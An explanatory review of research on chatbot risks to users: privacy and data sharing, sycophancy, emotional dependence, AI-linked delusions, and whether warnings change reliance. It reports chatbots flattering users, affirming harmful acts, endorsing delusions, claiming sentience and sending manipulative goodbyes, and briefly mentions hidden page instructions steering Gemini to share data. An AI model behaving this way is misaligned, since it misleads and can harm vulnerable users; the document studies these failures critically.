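Google warns users that Gemini in its Chrome browser may use page content they cannot see. It also warns that Gemini can make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly", and advises users to supervise it closely. This is hard to do when an instruction is hidden in the page, and people often hand over a task so that they don't have to watch it. It is more practical to disconnect accounts that a task does not need and to give permission for one action at a time, which Gemini allows.

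Data can also spread when everything works as intended. To complete a task, Gemini may give another company the user's name and address. That company follows its own privacy policy, and deleting the chat in Gemini does not delete the company's copy.

### Public facts, other people's secrets and deleted chats

A privacy breach can mean that a secret got out, but people also care about whether information stays in the setting for which they gave it. Three cases are hard to explain without this second concern.

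Suppose a school's website names a teacher, race results give the teacher's age and running club, and the club's website says where its members meet on Tuesdays. A chatbot with web search could combine these public facts for a stranger who wants to find the teacher on a Tuesday evening. The club published its meeting point for runners, and the stranger has a very different purpose. *Position* (2025) argues that LLMs make this kind of surveillance available to far more people. A determined stranger could always have done it with a search engine, but the effort involved used to protect most people, and a chatbot removes much of that effort.

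In another case, a user asks how to support a friend who has just told them about an HIV diagnosis. King and colleagues use HIV to show how a conversation can reveal more than the diagnosis, for example that someone became infected by injecting drugs. Most people would think it acceptable to ask a counsellor, who has a duty of confidentiality, which suggests that privacy isn't only about secrecy. A chatbot company, however, may store the conversation for months and show it to a reviewer, and the friend can't delete it or opt out because it is in somebody else's account. The user can get the same advice without giving the friend's name or explaining how the infection happened. Leaving out these details would not be enough if the user wrote "my brother", since anyone who could identify the user could probably identify the brother.

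Finally, suppose a user deletes a chat about a possible divorce, but a court has ordered the company to preserve its records for an unrelated lawsuit. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both allow for legal exceptions, and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* has carried a note saying that "recent legal developments" may affect how long the company keeps data from some services. Even if nobody ever reads the chat, the user has reason to object, because they wrote it believing they could erase it. The court may also have good reason for its order, because it can't settle a dispute if one side has deleted the evidence. The user normally has no say in the order, and opting out of having their chats used for training would not have helped.

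## Flattery, emotional dependence and delusion

People tell chatbots about divorces, illnesses and quarrels, and the replies are usually sympathetic, which can do harm. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Emotional dependence means a user feels they need the chatbot and becomes distressed when they can't use it. In rare cases, a chatbot's agreement seems to have strengthened users' delusions, such as one man's belief that he was trapped in a false universe.

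### Politeness, comfort and illness

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he shouted at his sister for arriving late to their father's funeral, and asks whether he was wrong. A polite chatbot might say that grief makes everyone short-tempered and that he owes her an apology. A sycophantic one would say that anybody would have shouted. Both replies are kind, but only the first includes something he may not want to hear.

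*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for a model affirming a user's actions or self-image, not just their claims. If a user wrote "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replied "You did what's right for you", it would be flattering the user by contradicting them. A test that counts only agreement with factual claims would miss this kind of flattery.

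*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures emotional dependence with a questionnaire that covers distress at separation from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. Feeling better after telling a chatbot about a bad day is not dependence. Dependence can result from loneliness as well as add to it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a user of an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, who was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

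Psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. Someone who gets a wrong date from a chatbot but drops it on seeing a calendar is only misinformed. The press often writes of "AI psychosis", but psychosis also involves symptoms such as disorganised thought, so Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions". They also point out that delusions about machines are old. A work from 1919 described a patient who believed in an "influencing machine" with invisible wires running to the bed. A delusion about ChatGPT is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT made someone ill.

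### Training on approval

Developers train chatbots partly on what people like, and many people like agreement, so training pushes the model towards agreement without anyone intending it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots. One was sycophantic, one was neutral and one challenged their views. Asked to choose one to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity.

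On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

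OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. This is the company's account of its own mistake, but it is fairly credible because it is embarrassing to the company.

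Long conversations can make these problems worse. If a user says early on that the neighbours are spying on them and the chatbot agrees, both statements stay in the text the model uses to predict its later replies. A memory feature can carry the belief into new conversations.

The content of the text before a question seems to matter more than its length. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), placing a one-paragraph profile of a matching user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points. A profile of a different kind of user made little difference, and a long technical text slightly reduced agreement. The effect of stored memories varies between models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was bad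 at building the profiles.

### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had voted that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. When users described harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, the models affirmed them in 47% of cases. Reddit votes are an imperfect moral standard, but the results held up when the researchers used other people's judgements instead.

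The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Two experiments that used invented conflicts, with 1,605 participants in total, found larger effects on people's judgements.

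Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. They found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Both results can be true, because feeling in the right is not quite the same as blaming someone else. But Ibrahim's result suggests that some of the effect Cheng found came from the critical chatbot's pushback.

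Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had marked this measure as exploratory in advance. However, the effect could be larger in ordinary use, because the experiment was short and its chatbots kept no memory between conversations.

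### Companionship and loneliness

Some people benefit from talking to chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did. This doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a therapist. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents" among users of companion chatbots. They were less lonely but also had more problematic use, so it would be wrong to call the chatbots simply "helpful" or "harmful" for them.

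In a trial reported by Fang and colleagues, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

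People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. Heavy use may not be the cause, because participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month may well talk to ChatGPT more. Participants were also randomly assigned a type of conversation and either text or voice, and these comparisons are better evidence of cause. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. At average levels of use, the expressive voice led to less dependence than text, so a more human-sounding chatbot isn't always riskier. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so we can learn little from the study about people who spend their evenings with a companion chatbot.

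*Living with AI Companions* (2026) comes closer to studying such users. For about a year, it followed people on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. It found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this, but the well-being of the other 743 at that point is unknown.

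The evidence on whether AI companions are addictive is also mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. It also describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages such as appeals to guilt.

Someone who depends on an AI companion also depends on the company that runs it. Users of the app Replika have reported intense loss after the company changed how their companions behaved. A company can also stop offering companions to some users. After wide press coverage of teenage suicides, including that of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, the company announced it would end open-ended roleplay for under-18s, as Moore and colleagues note.

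### Reports of delusion

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, according to press reports summarised by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In a medical case report, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who developed delusions about communicating with her dead brother. The chatbot had told her "You're not crazy", according to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Several sleepless nights may also have contributed to her delusions.

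Such reports show that the pattern occurs, but not how often, because nobody writes a case report about a person who chats for months and stays well. They also can't show that chatbots cause it, since we don't know what would have happened to Torres without one. The same caution applies to the seven lawsuits that two legal groups filed against OpenAI in November 2025, which make unproven allegations of dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide.

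Moore and colleagues obtained 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The team left out logs without signs of delusion, so these percentages describe only conversations that had gone badly wrong.

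Newer models do better on the same material, some much more than others. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave models 589 excerpts from such conversations and had another LLM judge their replies. The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had shown behaviour such as endorsing a delusion in 86% of replies. The rate was 16% for GPT-5.4 and 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. Part of the drop is due to the researchers deliberately picking excerpts with bad replies. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, its rate was only 50%, still far higher than GPT-5.4's. Replies got worse with longer histories. When 350 more of the earlier messages were included, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

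Hospital records give a better idea of how common serious cases are. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for terms such as "ChatGPT". They judged that 28 had psychosis linked to chatbot use, or about 1 in 7,700, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using it. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the cases linked to chatbot use, and it rarely set off new ones. But 61% of these patients were in their first episode of psychosis, so for many of them the illness had probably just begun.

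Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers noted that the model was sycophantic. But chatbot use also grew over those years, and doctors may have become more likely to record it. The figure of 1 in 7,700 doesn't measure a chatbot user's risk, because it includes patients who never used a chatbot and leaves out people who never sought help. Still, it fits the experience of John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist, who told Harvard (2026) that he had expected a wave of such patients and that it never came.

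### Small percentages of 800 million

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another estimate was that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and a further one was that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, as Platformer pointed out, so the smallest percentage is a lot of people:

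800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000

The other two estimates are 1.2 million each. Adding all three together would double-count users who show more than one kind of sign.

These figures count people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. Any group of 800 million will include many who are ill or suicidal for other reasons. OpenAI warns that rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose, for example, that 300 in every million users really show signs of psychosis. A detector that catches 240 of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users would flag about 740 people per million, or 0.074%. That is close to OpenAI's figure, but about two-thirds of those people would have been flagged wrongly.

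OpenAI reported at the same time that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's own standards in these areas. But JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a study by outside researchers, found that all three versions of ChatGPT tested gave high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic prompts, though GPT-5 did better than the free product.

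### Misled by true statements

"AI can make mistakes" is a poor warning against sycophancy because a sycophantic reply doesn't have to contain a mistake. A man who shouted at his sister, for example, can't look up whether he was right to. Even when the facts can be checked, a chatbot can mislead by choosing which true things to mention.

Chandra and colleagues show how this happens in a simulation. A user is undecided on a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user voices an opinion, usually the one they find more likely, and the chatbot reports one of two new facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. For example, one fact may be that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu jab. The user then revises their belief using Bayes'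 rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Each misleading fact multiplies the odds of the false belief by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A user who starts out 50% sure of the false belief is 60% sure after one misleading fact, and more than 99% sure once misleading facts outnumber the others by 12.

A chatbot that picks facts at random will mislead 40% of the time, so the user usually drifts towards the truth. If it instead picks a fact that supports what the user has just said whenever there is one, a user who voices the false belief will hear a misleading fact 64% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the two facts supports that belief (1 − 0.6²). These facts are all true, but they make the user more likely to voice the false belief again.

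In 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of sycophancy, users became 99% sure of a false belief more often with a sycophantic chatbot than with an impartial one, even when the sycophantic chatbot reported only true facts. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic fared much better but were not fully protected. They were more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that reported only true facts than to one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

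The simulation shows only that this can happen, not how often, because real people also have friends, newspapers and doubts of their own. But Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both carried on even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

Reminding users that a chatbot is not human, as some laws require, may not help much either. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it swayed their view of the conflict about as much. It might be more useful to tell the man who shouted at his sister that the chatbot has only his side of the story.

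## Trust, reliance and the case for telling users

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but hardly changed how much they relied on it. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, or whether the chatbot's answer changes what someone decides or does. A warning can therefore lower users' trust without reducing their mistakes.

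### From an answer to a decision

In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish reliance from scepticism and verification, which may come before it. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification means checking it against another source. The review treats attempted and successful verification separately because a person can try to verify an answer and fail.

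Suppose a man who takes warfarin asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for his back, and it wrongly says yes. He then reads an article about chatbot errors and trusts the chatbot less, but he still relies on its answer and takes the tablets, because his back hurts and he can't reach his doctor on a Sunday. If there had been no ibuprofen in the house, he might have trusted the chatbot completely and still not acted on its answer.

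He may also suspect that the answer is wrong but not ring the pharmacist, which is scepticism without verification. Or he may ask the pharmacist without suspecting anything, because he asks about every new medicine. If he looks up ibuprofen on a web page that doesn't mention warfarin, he has tried to verify the answer and failed. Even a successful check may not change what he does. If the pharmacist tells him not to take ibuprofen with warfarin, he may still do so because he remembers taking both last year and feeling fine.

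Few researchers measure all of these steps. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. If people follow a chatbot less after a warning, most of these studies can't show whether those people doubted the answer, checked it or avoided the chatbot. One study in the review logged what 77 people did while working with a model that sometimes gave false information. Those who relied on it too much sometimes hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it.

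The review describes two ways scepticism can start. Something in the answer may look wrong, such as a contradiction, or the user may know that a kind of content, such as medical guidance or a citation, is risky and doubt it even when it looks plausible. The second kind of scepticism would help the man with the sore back more, because the false answer reads well. But none of the studies compared how closely people examine different kinds of content, so we don't know how well this second kind works. Chatbot users are also usually trying to get something done, and they rarely ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them.

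### Following too much and following too little

Appropriate reliance means following the chatbot when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure it by asking people for their own answer, showing them the chatbot's, and then asking again. They can then calculate how often people who were wrong switch to the chatbot's correct answer, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the chatbot is wrong.

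As a hypothetical example, take 100 cases of each kind and a warning that makes people less willing to follow the chatbot.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, chatbot right: the person switches | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Person right, chatbot wrong: the person stays | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 |

With the warning, people follow the chatbot into an error 40 times instead of 60, so overreliance has fallen. But they also ignore it 40 times when it is right, up from 20, so they make no more correct decisions than before. If a study showed people only wrong answers, the warning would look like a success. In the medicine example, a person can end up with the same bleed by ignoring the chatbot's correct warning about ibuprofen or by letting it talk them out of a correct belief that the drug is dangerous.

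The outcome also depends on how often the chatbot is right when it disagrees with the user. If it is right in 160 of the 200 cases, people make 144 correct decisions before the warning (accepting 128 right answers and rejecting 16 wrong ones) and only 120 after it (accepting 96 and rejecting 24). A warning that makes people equally wary of every answer therefore does more harm as chatbots improve. To help, a warning has to raise the share of wrong answers people reject without lowering the share of right answers they accept by as much, and people can only do this if they can tell good answers from bad ones.

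Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that people are not very good at judging when to trust a chatbot. They had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot disagreed with it more, including when it was right.

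More encouragingly, people who said they knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly worse when it was right. A good warning should have roughly this effect. However, participants rated their own knowledge, and people who know a lot about chatbots probably differ from others in many ways, so the study can't show that teaching people would produce the same result.

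### When checking pays

If the user and the chatbot are both wrong, choosing between their answers doesn't help, and only another source can reveal the error. But nobody can check everything. Checking an answer is worth the trouble when

chance of error × chance that checking finds it × loss avoided > cost of checking

For the medicine question, assume again that one answer in a hundred is false and that one in twenty people who act on a false answer has a serious bleed. If avoiding a bleed is worth £20,000, then avoiding a false answer is worth £1,000 on average to someone who would have acted on it. A pharmacist would catch the error perhaps 90% of the time, so the expected benefit of phoning one is 0.01 × 0.9 × £1,000 = £9. If the call takes five minutes and that time is worth £2 to the person, they should ring.

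Suppose instead that the chatbot recommends a film. There is a 30% chance that the person won't like it, reviews would reveal this half the time, and a dull evening costs them £5. The benefit of reading reviews is 0.3 × 0.5 × £5 = £0.75, but the ten minutes of reading cost £4. Checking isn't worth it, even though the chatbot is wrong 30 times as often as in the medicine example, so someone who never checks film recommendations isn't being careless.

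The chance that checking finds the error depends on the source. If the man with the sore back asks the same chatbot again, and this exposes the error only one time in ten, the expected benefit drops from £9 to £1. A second confident answer may also stop him from ringing the pharmacist. Sources that look independent may not be. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 students while they used Microsoft's Copilot. Many said they would check its answers with a search engine, although they believed Copilot had already searched the web and summarised the results. If an error came from a web page, their own search could easily have led them to the same page.

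People seem to check a chatbot's answers more from habit than by weighing up each question. Yazan and colleagues tracked which web pages their 199 participants opened. Of these, 82 looked at sources other than AI for all six questions, and 63 never did. Participants were no more likely to look when the chatbot was wrong. Opening more ordinary web pages didn't predict more correct answers, perhaps because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. By the rule above, the 63 who never looked may have been sensible, since a correct answer earned them only 10 pence. A better test would be whether the same people check when their health is at stake.

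Users often know how serious a mistake would be and how long it would take to check an answer by phone, but they are much less likely to know the chance that the answer is wrong. The warning "AI can make mistakes" means only that this chance isn't zero, which is equally true of an answer about a medicine and an answer about a film.

### Five premises

The case for disclosure, as a way of making chatbots safer to use, depends on five premises:

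1. Users misjudge the risks.
2. They notice the message and understand it.
3. The message changes what they believe.
4. The changed beliefs lead to better decisions.
5. The gains exceed the side effects.

A disclosure can fail at any of these points. The man with the sore back may already know that chatbots make mistakes, or may never notice the warning at the bottom of the window. He may read it and think it doesn't apply to common medicines, or believe it and take the tablets anyway.

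Suppose 60% of users misjudge a risk, half of those notice and understand a message about it, half of those change their beliefs, and half of those make a better decision as a result. The message then helps only 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5% of users. That could still be worthwhile, because a line of text is very easy to add and a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. But if the same line leads another 8% to ignore correct answers, it does more harm than good, assuming those mistakes are as serious as the ones it prevents.

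Another argument for disclosure doesn't depend on whether it improves users' decisions. People may have a right to know what they are using and how it can fail, just as they have a right to know what is in their food. I find this hard to deny, but it would not show that a warning protects anyone.

### What users already believe

Many people misunderstand how chatbots work. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) describes a US survey that asked what an AI tool does when someone asks it a question. Only 28% correctly said it predicts words from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct and 44% choosing the database, so experience alone does not seem to correct the mistake.

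A chatbot may make up an answer when it lacks the information, while someone who thinks of it as a database might expect it to give no answer. But people can be wrong about how something works and still have a fair idea of how often it fails, as many drivers do with their cars. Thinking of a chatbot as a database is also less wrong than it used to be, because many chatbots now search the web. Seymour and colleagues found that most of their students pictured Copilot as a search engine that summarises its results, which is fairly close to what it does.

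Those students also knew that chatbots make things up, and many said they would check anything with real consequences. Yet they were often satisfied just to see links. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and assumed that a linked page was reliable because it came from the National Health Service. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to be about conversations with people in distress, and "thyme" was part of a mnemonic. This student would have learned nothing new from another reminder that AI makes mistakes. The sample was small and came from one university, so other users may know less.

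Polls also show that many people worry about AI in general. In the Pew survey from February 2026, 40% of US adults thought AI would harm society, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Good Morning America reported Pew's finding that 71% expected AI to make personal information less secure. People can hold these views and still believe what a chatbot tells them about ibuprofen. Some may not have been thinking of chatbots when they answered. When the survey asked what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026).

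The media may be part of the reason so few people know how chatbots work. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, analysed 21,773 items about LLMs in health from December 2022 to December 2024: news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos, and Reddit posts. The tone was mostly positive and became more so over time, although news articles were neutral on average. One video described chatbots as "the doctors you can always trust".

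Zhou and colleagues conclude that the coverage lacked a thorough account of the risks. This seems a little unfair to the news, since 79% of articles mentioned risks to information, mostly specific problems such as wrong or invented answers. TikTok and Reddit posts mentioned risks much less. The bigger gap was in explaining how LLMs generate text, which about 31% of YouTube videos did, compared with fewer than 3% of items in each of the other four channels. An LLM sorted the items and made some mistakes, but probably not enough to explain a difference this large. The researchers didn't ask audiences what they believed, so the study can't show that the coverage caused the misunderstanding.

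### Less knowledge, more enthusiasm

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people with less AI literacy (knowledge of AI, as measured by a test) were generally keener to use AI. One might expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose people who knew more about AI.

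In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how much they would let a chatbot do on four writing assignments, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Students who got ten fewer questions right scored about half a point higher on this scale. In another study, of 401 adults, those who scored lower on a test also reported using AI tools more often in the previous six months.

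In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI rated it as less capable and feared its effect on humanity more, yet they were still slightly more interested in using it. Tully and colleagues' explanation is that people who don't know how a program can write a love poem are more likely to see it as magical and be awed by it. But for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

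A typical warning tries to make people think that AI is less capable and more dangerous than they had assumed. The people who knew least about AI already tended to think this, and it didn't put them off AI. So the fourth premise, that changed beliefs improve decisions, looks doubtful for such warnings. Explaining how chatbots work might do more, but Tully and colleagues point out that making AI less mysterious could also make it less appealing. Companies therefore have a commercial reason not to explain their products too well.

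These results are correlations, and enthusiasm for using AI is different from following it when it is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the people least able to spot false answers may also be the least critical of them, but note that nobody has yet studied enthusiasm and reliance together.

### Why an accurate model can mislead

Users can also misjudge the risk because a chatbot's test results are so good. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios as if they were the patient. One scenario described a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants named the conditions they had considered and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the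 best course of action for each, and four others had listed the possible causes of the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The group without an assigned chatbot had odds of naming a relevant condition about 1.8 times as high as those of people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without an assigned chatbot.

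On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with users, down from 95% when they had the whole scenario. One reason was that users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

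Even more was lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, which is little better than if they had picked at random from the suggestions. Distrusting the models more would not have solved this, because many users had already failed to adopt a correct suggestion.

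A model may identify the right condition 95% of the time when it is given complete scenarios written by doctors, but that figure doesn't account for what a worried person leaves out or which suggestion they believe. If a company truthfully advertised the figure, users might mistake it for their own chance of finding out what was wrong with them. Exam results have the same problem. On multiple-choice questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where fewer than 20% of the people using them succeeded.

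The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and companies have since released much better models. A model that asks about missing symptoms could narrow the gap considerably, although Bean and colleagues were unsure whether higher test scores would lead to better results for users. The participants also weren't ill, and real patients know their own symptoms better than someone who has just read about them. That can't explain why the group without an assigned chatbot did better, because they were imagining their symptoms too.

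The same thing can happen with a newer model and an easier question. If the man with the sore back doesn't mention that he takes warfarin, the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen could pass an accuracy test and still lead to bleeding.

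## Standing disclaimers, labels and model cards

Standing disclaimers, like the one at the bottom of ChatGPT's window, have changed people's decisions little or not at all in most experiments, although they worked better in one trial with logic questions. They are so familiar that Zhou and colleagues used a standard one as the baseline in a health experiment with 500 people.

### The current wording

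Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the wording "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. This wording doesn't tell users which information is important or how to check it. OpenAI gives much more detail on a help page, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* (as of October 2026), but users have to leave the conversation to find it. There, OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can make up quotes and studies, give wrong answers confidently, and present one side of a dispute as the whole truth. It advises people to treat ChatGPT's output as a first draft, open the links it cites, and verify quotes, data and technical information. It also warns that ChatGPT can't reliably tell whether it wrote a particular essay.

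Anthropic has a similar page, *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* The page warns that Claude can produce quotes that look authoritative but have no basis in fact, and tells users not to rely on Claude as their only source.

Employers can also affect how prominent a disclaimer is. Microsoft (2025) told business customers that administrators would be able to bold the disclaimer in Copilot Chat and add their own link. A hospital could link to a list of questions its staff should never leave to Copilot, which would be more useful than the bold type.

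### Noticing, understanding and habituation

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) summarises research on how warnings work. People have to notice a warning, understand it and then act on it, and they also have to see it as relevant to their decision. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is easy to understand, so it is more likely to fail at one of the other steps.

People also get used to warnings, which psychologists call habituation. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) cites research on alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, a standing disclaimer proves unfounded 99 times out of 100. Users also can't use it to tell which answers are wrong, because it appears with all of them, so it is quite reasonable for them to ignore it.

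Direct evidence of habituation to chatbot disclaimers is limited. Todkar showed 52 people short texts about finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or nowhere, and reports signs of "banner blindness" for the texts about AI. This finding rests on a negligible difference: people rated the influence of a banner at 3.11 out of 5, compared with 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. The ratings probably don't measure influence very well, since people gave the second rating without having seen a disclaimer.

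There is better evidence that people don't take in a disclaimer even the first time. *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (Henestrosa, 2025) describes an experiment in which people read a short statement about AI and then had to pick out its two points from a list of four. Of 665 people who had passed the earlier checks, 154 failed. They had just read the statement as part of a paid study, whereas the answer a chat user came for draws attention away from the disclaimer at the bottom of the window.

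### Medical students and ambiguous cases

Kıyak and colleagues gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis, students read an explanation of why the other one was correct, attributed to ChatGPT, and could then change their answer. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it.

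The word "fail" in the paper's title is a little strong, because the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The estimated odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. If 15.3% of diagnoses are changed at the start, that interval corresponds to rates from about 8% to about 32%.

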